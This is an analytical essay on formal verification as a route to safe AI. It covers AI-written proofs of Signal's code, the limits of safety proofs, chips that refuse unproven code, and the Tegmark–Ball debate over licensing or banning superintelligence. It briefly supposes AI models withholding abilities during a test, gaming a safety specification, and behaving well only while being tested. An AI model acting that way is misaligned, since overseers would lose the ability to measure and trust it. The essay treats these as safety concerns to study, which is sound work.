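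Chaudhuri and colleagues worked on the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. They describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Signal Shot's second stage has roughly the same goal, though they achieved it with a different technical method. Samuel Schlesinger of Google co-wrote the DeepMind paper, and BAIF lists him as a collaborator, so the projects share at least one contributor.

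The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or about one for every 250 lines of proof. These contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. Schneier (2026) reports in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* that the project took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. The agents found no new flaws in the parts they examined. When the researchers tried older versions of Signal with known flaws, the agents identified the flaws and the proofs failed, which is useful evidence that the specifications weren't trivially weak.

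The 2023 forecast has also held up well for proofs about programs, at least when experts supply the specifications and the program already exists. DeepMind's agents didn't write Signal, so their result supports the proving half of vericoding. The zlib result is closer to the whole process, although the AI still started from a working C program.

Tegmark said in November 2025 that Signal "will be the first ever formally verified messaging app". A year later, important parts of its encryption have been formally verified, but the app as a whole has not. DeepMind's proof covers a small program that uses libsignal for one-to-one chats, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the proof leaves out group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, and key generation. The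 proof doesn't cover Signal's servers either.

Those gaps matter in practice. *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal* (Truong, Terzo and Paterson, 2026) describes two practical attacks that came from poorly documented features that earlier formal analyses had missed. Proofs also need rechecking when software changes, because a proof about one compiled program doesn't automatically apply to the next release. The security company Cryspen describes one way to do this in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. Its earlier proofs about part of Signal's code are rechecked automatically when engineers make changes, and any change that breaks a proof is flagged.

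### How to test self-export

None of these projects tests Tegmark's conjecture. People invented Signal's protocol and zlib's compression method, and many of the benchmark's problems have well-known solutions that the models may have read during training. A model that writes a correct sorting program from a human specification hasn't shown that it can turn a skill it learned from examples into code when nobody has written that skill down.

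Researchers could directly test whether a language model can turn what it has learned into an ordinary program. They would invent a complicated rule, train the model on examples without stating the rule, and confirm that the model gets new examples right. They would then ask it to write a program that follows the same rule, without showing it the examples again, and compare the program's score on new inputs with the model's. If guessing gets 50% right, the model gets 90% and the program gets 70%, then the program has captured half of the model's improvement over guessing.

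Repeating this with more and less capable models would show whether the share grows. Invented rules might be too easy, though, because a researcher has to be able to write them down. A harder test would use skills for which people have no good algorithm, such as translation, and measure how closely a model's program could match the model's own performance. The researchers would also have to stop the model from copying its weights into the program.

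A low score could mean either that the model can't describe what it learned or that it is withholding some of it. Formal verification can't distinguish between the two, because a proof can show that the exported program meets its specification but not that the program includes everything the network learned.

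## What a safety proof covers and the laws Tegmark wants

The full title of the 2023 paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". To justify "only", Tegmark and Omohundro use a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1929: if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. Even the largest computers have only finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They think a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and that a malicious one would exploit it.

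### Testing the "only path" argument

The first step is right, though finiteness does most of the work. Imagine a controller for the traffic lights at a crossing. It cycles through four states: north–south green, all red, east–west green, all red. To prove that both directions are never green at once, you can list the four states and check each one. If the controller could reach a fifth state with both directions green, the steps leading there would be the flaw. Every finite machine has either a proof or a flaw in this sense. (For infinite structures it's less simple. Some true statements about whole numbers have no proof from the usual axioms, and they fail only in strange models that nobody had in mind.)

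But people usually know only that nobody has found a proof, not that none exists. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Nobody could write out a proof that lists them all, and there may not be a short one, so a safe system could remain unproven forever. This is a good reason to design systems with a proof in mind from the start, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend, but it doesn't show that every unproven system is unsafe.

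A flaw can also exist without being useful to an attacker. Strictly speaking, a computer protected by a 256-bit key violates the rule that nobody gets in without authorisation, because an intruder could guess the key, though this would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts. Cryptographers therefore prove something weaker, that an attacker with limited computing power has a negligible chance of success, and they usually have to assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. Tegmark and Omohundro use cryptography as their model, so even the kind of proof they prefer often depends on unproven assumptions.

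They accept that a system could be safe without anyone checking a proof. But they object that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate, and they call proof the only "absolutely trustable information". A proof can't give people certainty about the world, though, which weakens their argument.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof is about a mathematical description of a system. Suppose someone proves that a program will halt within a day. If the description omits an operating system bug that lets the program overwrite its own code, the program may still be running a week later even though the proof is valid.

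Tegmark and Omohundro would prove the operating system correct too, but attackers could still exploit the hardware. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of their chips. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program reads one row of memory so many times that bits flip in the row next to it.

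The gap is wider for machines that move around. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending this kind of work, quotes a critic's example from the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers formally verified the lander's software, but their guarantee didn't cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

Engineers also have to decide what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. If engineers use something easier to measure as a stand-in, a capable system may engage in specification hacking, satisfying the stand-in while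 still hurting people.

In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro reply by proposing to start with properties that people can already state. Besides secure logins, they suggest proving that encrypted messages stay private and that critical infrastructure resists hackers. They see plenty of room for improvement, and mention that the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years.

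The difficulty of a safety proof can depend on how the requirement is worded. Proving "This machine never makes harmful DNA" would require predicting what any sequence could do to a human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proposal of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Proving "This machine never makes any of the sequences on this list" only requires comparing sequences, and Dalrymple and colleagues include a synthesiser like that among their easy early targets. The list would stop someone from ordering smallpox, but it might not stop a new virus designed by an AI, which is one of the dangers Tegmark and Omohundro most want to prevent.

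### Hardware that refuses unproven code

To stop people from running unproven networks, Tegmark and Omohundro want provably compliant hardware, meaning devices that provably meet their own specifications. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that won't fly into buildings, and a graphics chip (GPU) that won't run a program without a proof. Such a device checks the proof or a cryptographic signature against its rules before acting.

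They describe how this could stop a terrorist group that uses AI to make and spread a virus. The AI would not output a design without a proof that the design was safe for humans. If the group tried another AI, the data centre's chips would not run it. The DNA synthesiser would not fill the order, and the drones would not fly. This layering is attractive because the group would have to get past every device. But several of the devices would need a proof about harm to people, and nobody knows how to write that kind of proof.

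People who own a chip can also open it and change it. The paper proposes sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that attackers could then easily disable the device by setting off the sensors. Phones and computers already contain secure chips that could serve as a starting point, but the scheme's foundations did not exist in 2023. The paper's open problems include a theory of provably compliant hardware, formal models of tamper detection and sensors that provably work.

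The scheme would also have to be nearly universal. A proof about Signal's code helps Signal's users no matter what other apps do, but a chip that refuses unproven code achieves little if another data centre has chips that accept it. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards and for a legal duty on every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware. Chips already sold would remain a problem for years.

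Someone would have to write the rules that all these chips enforce, which makes the scheme a form of government as much as a safety feature. The paper suggests building procedures for changing the rules, such as a vote, into the hardware. It also says control over GPUs and the factories that make them could be used to slow the progress of the most advanced AI.

### World models and probability bounds

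*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark wrote with 16 others, including Omohundro, Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, is more open about the gap between a proof and the real world. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the model. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other vehicles, pedestrians, weather and the car's own sensors.

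The AI can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check it or its outputs. Tegmark prefers to replace the network with ordinary code, but that is one option among several. The verifier can give a quantitative safety bound, which is a justified upper limit on the probability that a system causes a specified harm. It doesn't have to show that harm is impossible.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how the guarantee weakens when the world model might be wrong. Suppose an AI's plan provably meets the specification in the model, and the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the plan will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Over 10,000 steps, this lower bound falls to about 37%. All the doubt comes from the 1 in 10,000 figure, which someone has to estimate from evidence. So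 the method still has the dependence on evidence that the 2023 paper objected to.

Defenders reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. They also say a model can be correct without being exact. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50, and that could be enough for the proof. While the system runs, a monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens. If they differ, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over.

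This should work well for temperatures, but it's much harder for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of human behaviour and verifying the AI's plan against all of it. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic asked how anyone would do this for human psychology. If the model includes every possible reaction a reader could have, no chatbot can pass, because some imaginable reader would do something terrible after any sentence. But a model that excludes those reactions may be wrong about real readers.

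In another comment on the post, a reader called it "risible" to claim that anyone could verify non-trivial safety properties, and said that a monitor would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The second complaint is a bit unfair, since the guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. But "guaranteed" does mean much less here than most people would expect. A reader replying in the same discussion still saw value in using AI to secure software, where the world model can be small.

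### The comparison with drug approval

In his December 2023 talk, Tegmark said the binary adder showed that proofs about learned algorithms were "not impossible", which made it easier to defend his policy proposal. He wanted AGI without quantitative safety bounds to be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The adder is very weak evidence that anyone could prove something similar about AGI, but he needs some evidence of feasibility because companies will object to a law that nobody can obey.

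The 2023 paper also compares AI regulation to drug regulation. A company must convince experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug meets safety standards before selling it. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same for potentially harmful AI, except that hardware would enforce the standards automatically. They expect this to make companies invest heavily in safety research, as drug companies do in clinical trials.

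Tegmark described a less demanding version in November 2025, when he debated Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he proposed that companies measure a system's harms and benefits, and that independent experts with no money at stake decide whether to approve it. His example was thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, and he said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. He was wrong, because the FDA refused to approve thalidomide and most of the roughly 10,000 affected babies were born in other countries. The FDA's refusal supports his argument for independent approval better than the claim he made.

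Drug approval is a much better precedent for licensing AI than for requiring proof that it is safe. Nobody proves that a drug is safe for every patient. Trials produce statistics, and regulators accept some side effects. Tegmark's other example, nuclear power, also relies on a limit on probability. He said developers must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

There is a reason to ask for more from AI than from drugs, though, because an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only until it is over. Dalrymple and colleagues use this to argue that testing alone can't establish the safety of very capable systems. Testing is also weaker than it may seem in ordinary cases. A self-driving car that fails on average once per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of covering a million miles safely, yet they say that a car that does so probably has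 a lower failure rate than that.

### From the pause letter to a ban on superintelligence

FLI's best-known campaign began in March 2023 with an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. In October, Tegmark gave evidence to a US Senate forum as both an MIT professor and FLI's president. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) stressed that the letter had called only for a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", not for a pause in all AI development.

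Tegmark asked Congress to require independent audits and licences for highly capable general-purpose AI, and for narrower AI in high-risk uses. The developer would have to prove that a system was suitable, and "if such proof cannot be provided, the system should not be deployed". Here "proof" means evidence that satisfies a regulator, not a machine-checked proof. He also said regulation protects innovation. He wrote that the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

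In the statement, Tegmark used his MIT research as a warning. He praised his students' progress in interpretability but said much work remained before anyone could reliably understand the most advanced systems. Less than seven weeks later, in the December talk, he used results from the same research programme to argue that safety proofs were feasible. The two claims are compatible, because the current lack of understanding supports the need for a law, while the progress supports the view that companies could comply with it.

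FLI's October 2025 statement, which the host read out at the start of the debate, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't mention proof. Proven code might help scientists reach a consensus, but no technical result could substitute for public buy-in.

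In 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) pressed the White House for binding rules on AI. Its *White House Working Group on AI* (2026) asked in May for a pre-release review "with real teeth", and compared such oversight with that of aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in June. Aguirre welcomed it in FLI's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and so rules out an "FDA for AI".

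Tegmark's recent argument is broader than safety. In an October 2026 interview reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), he said people should see superintelligence as a new species because it could copy itself and build its own factories. He asked whether humans would still be in charge, and if not, why they should agree to that. Someone could accept this argument without knowing anything about formal verification. But Tegmark is the clearest link between the research and the campaigns, since he chairs FLI and his MIT group works with BAIF.

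### What tool AI is for

Tegmark presents these laws as a way to steer companies toward tool AI, his term for AI that is useful for particular purposes and stays under human control. In his November 2025 talk, he said people could cure cancer and travel to the stars largely with controllable tools, if they took the time to work out how. The Senate statement similarly claimed that the AI of 2023 could deliver nearly all the benefits people had thought of so far.

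His examples of tool AI in the debate were self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is a neural network with no proof of correctness, so tool AI isn't necessarily proven code. If chips ran only proven programs, AlphaFold would need some kind of proof before it could run. A modest proof might be enough, such as one showing that the program only outputs protein shapes and can't connect to the internet. In the debate, Tegmark was content to leave such tools to ordinary liability law and reserve strict advance approval for systems like superintelligence.

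### Dean Ball's case against a ban

Ball first objected in the debate that a ban needs a definition of superintelligence. He expects that by about 2030 an AI could have largely solved mathematics and be better than any human at law and coding, without being dangerous. A legal definition could easily ban such a system. Tegmark answered that the law could instead list unacceptable outcomes, such as overthrowing the government, and leave companies to show that their systems won't cause them. He said FLI had deliberately kept its statement vague to build political will before experts drafted the details. This is a reasonable way to run a campaign, but it meant that Tegmark spent much of the debate defending licensing, and Ball noted that he had said little in defence of the ban itself.

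Ball also doubted that companies could show such things. Aviation regulators ask for positive facts about a plane's parts, such as whether the turbine blades meet a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. Someone would also have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that, and Ball thinks such a monopoly would be dangerous too.

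Ball's strongest argument is about how regulators behave over time. If the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he wouldn't worry much about the results. But he expects a real regulator to take on other concerns, such as job losses, and threatened industries to use it to block useful technology. He said the FDA shows how old assumptions get locked in, because it tests drugs on large populations while many diseases turn out to need treatments tailored to one patient. He would rather regulate physical choke points, such as companies that synthesise DNA, and let general standards develop from experience. His worst fear is a tyranny in which a small group controls AI and most people have little power, and he thinks licensing makes that more likely.

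This last objection applies more strongly to Tegmark's hardware scheme than to his licensing proposal, because whoever sets the rules for every powerful chip would have enormous power. But Ball's preference for learning from experience works badly if the first serious mistake is fatal. Ball accepted that liability can't deal with disasters too big for any company to pay for, and that other kinds of public policy make sense in those cases.

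Ball and Tegmark disagreed most about the odds. Ball put the chance that AI takes control and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark said that without regulation, the chance of humans losing control was over 90%. He cited a paper in which he and three MIT students calculated that a popular method of controlling superintelligence would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That figure applies to one method and doesn't estimate the chance of disaster. But Ball's 0.01% isn't negligible, because if the disaster killed all eight billion people, the expected death toll would be 800,000. So his case depends mostly on his view that regulation would be costly and might not make anyone safer.

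Ball also doubts that other countries would go along with a ban. Tegmark replied that China's leaders like control too much to allow a system that could overthrow them. His evidence was a second-hand story from Elon Musk about a 2023 meeting with Chinese officials, which is weak support for expecting China to agree to a treaty.

### Would a proof requirement ever let anyone through?

The effect of a law requiring safety proofs depends on what developers must prove. Nobody can currently state "this AGI will never harm people" in a formal language, so requiring a proof of it would ban AGI indefinitely. A law that required a proven bound on the probability of a few named harms, in a world model that regulators had approved, might allow some systems. For general-purpose systems that deal with people, that proof would still require a model of human behaviour that nobody has.

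The critic who asked about human psychology said that if the proposal comes down to "don't build such AIs", its defenders should say so. If it limits AI to tasks where formal verification works, the critic wanted them to estimate how much of the economy those tasks cover. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but says that doing so instead of building generally capable AI would be "uncompetitive". If only one company followed Tegmark's plan, it would probably lose customers to one that didn't, which is also why Tegmark wants the rules to bind everyone.

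Tegmark has been fairly open about accepting a long wait. In his Senate statement, he said regulators should approve no "uncontrollable AI" until people could be "absolutely certain" that they had sufficient protocols to keep it in check. That is a stricter standard than drugs or reactors have to meet. In the debate, he said it would be much better to build superintelligence safely in 20 years than to rush it in three.

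Several of Tegmark's arguments for such laws would still hold even if formal verification never got beyond ordinary software. He argues that liability is no use after human extinction, that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own products, and that the public should have a say in whether anyone builds something that could replace humans as the dominant species. But hardware could not enforce the laws automatically, because the chips would have no proofs to check. Tegmark would also lose his most specific answer to the objection that the ban would last forever, since verified code is his main proposal for how a developer could one day earn approval.
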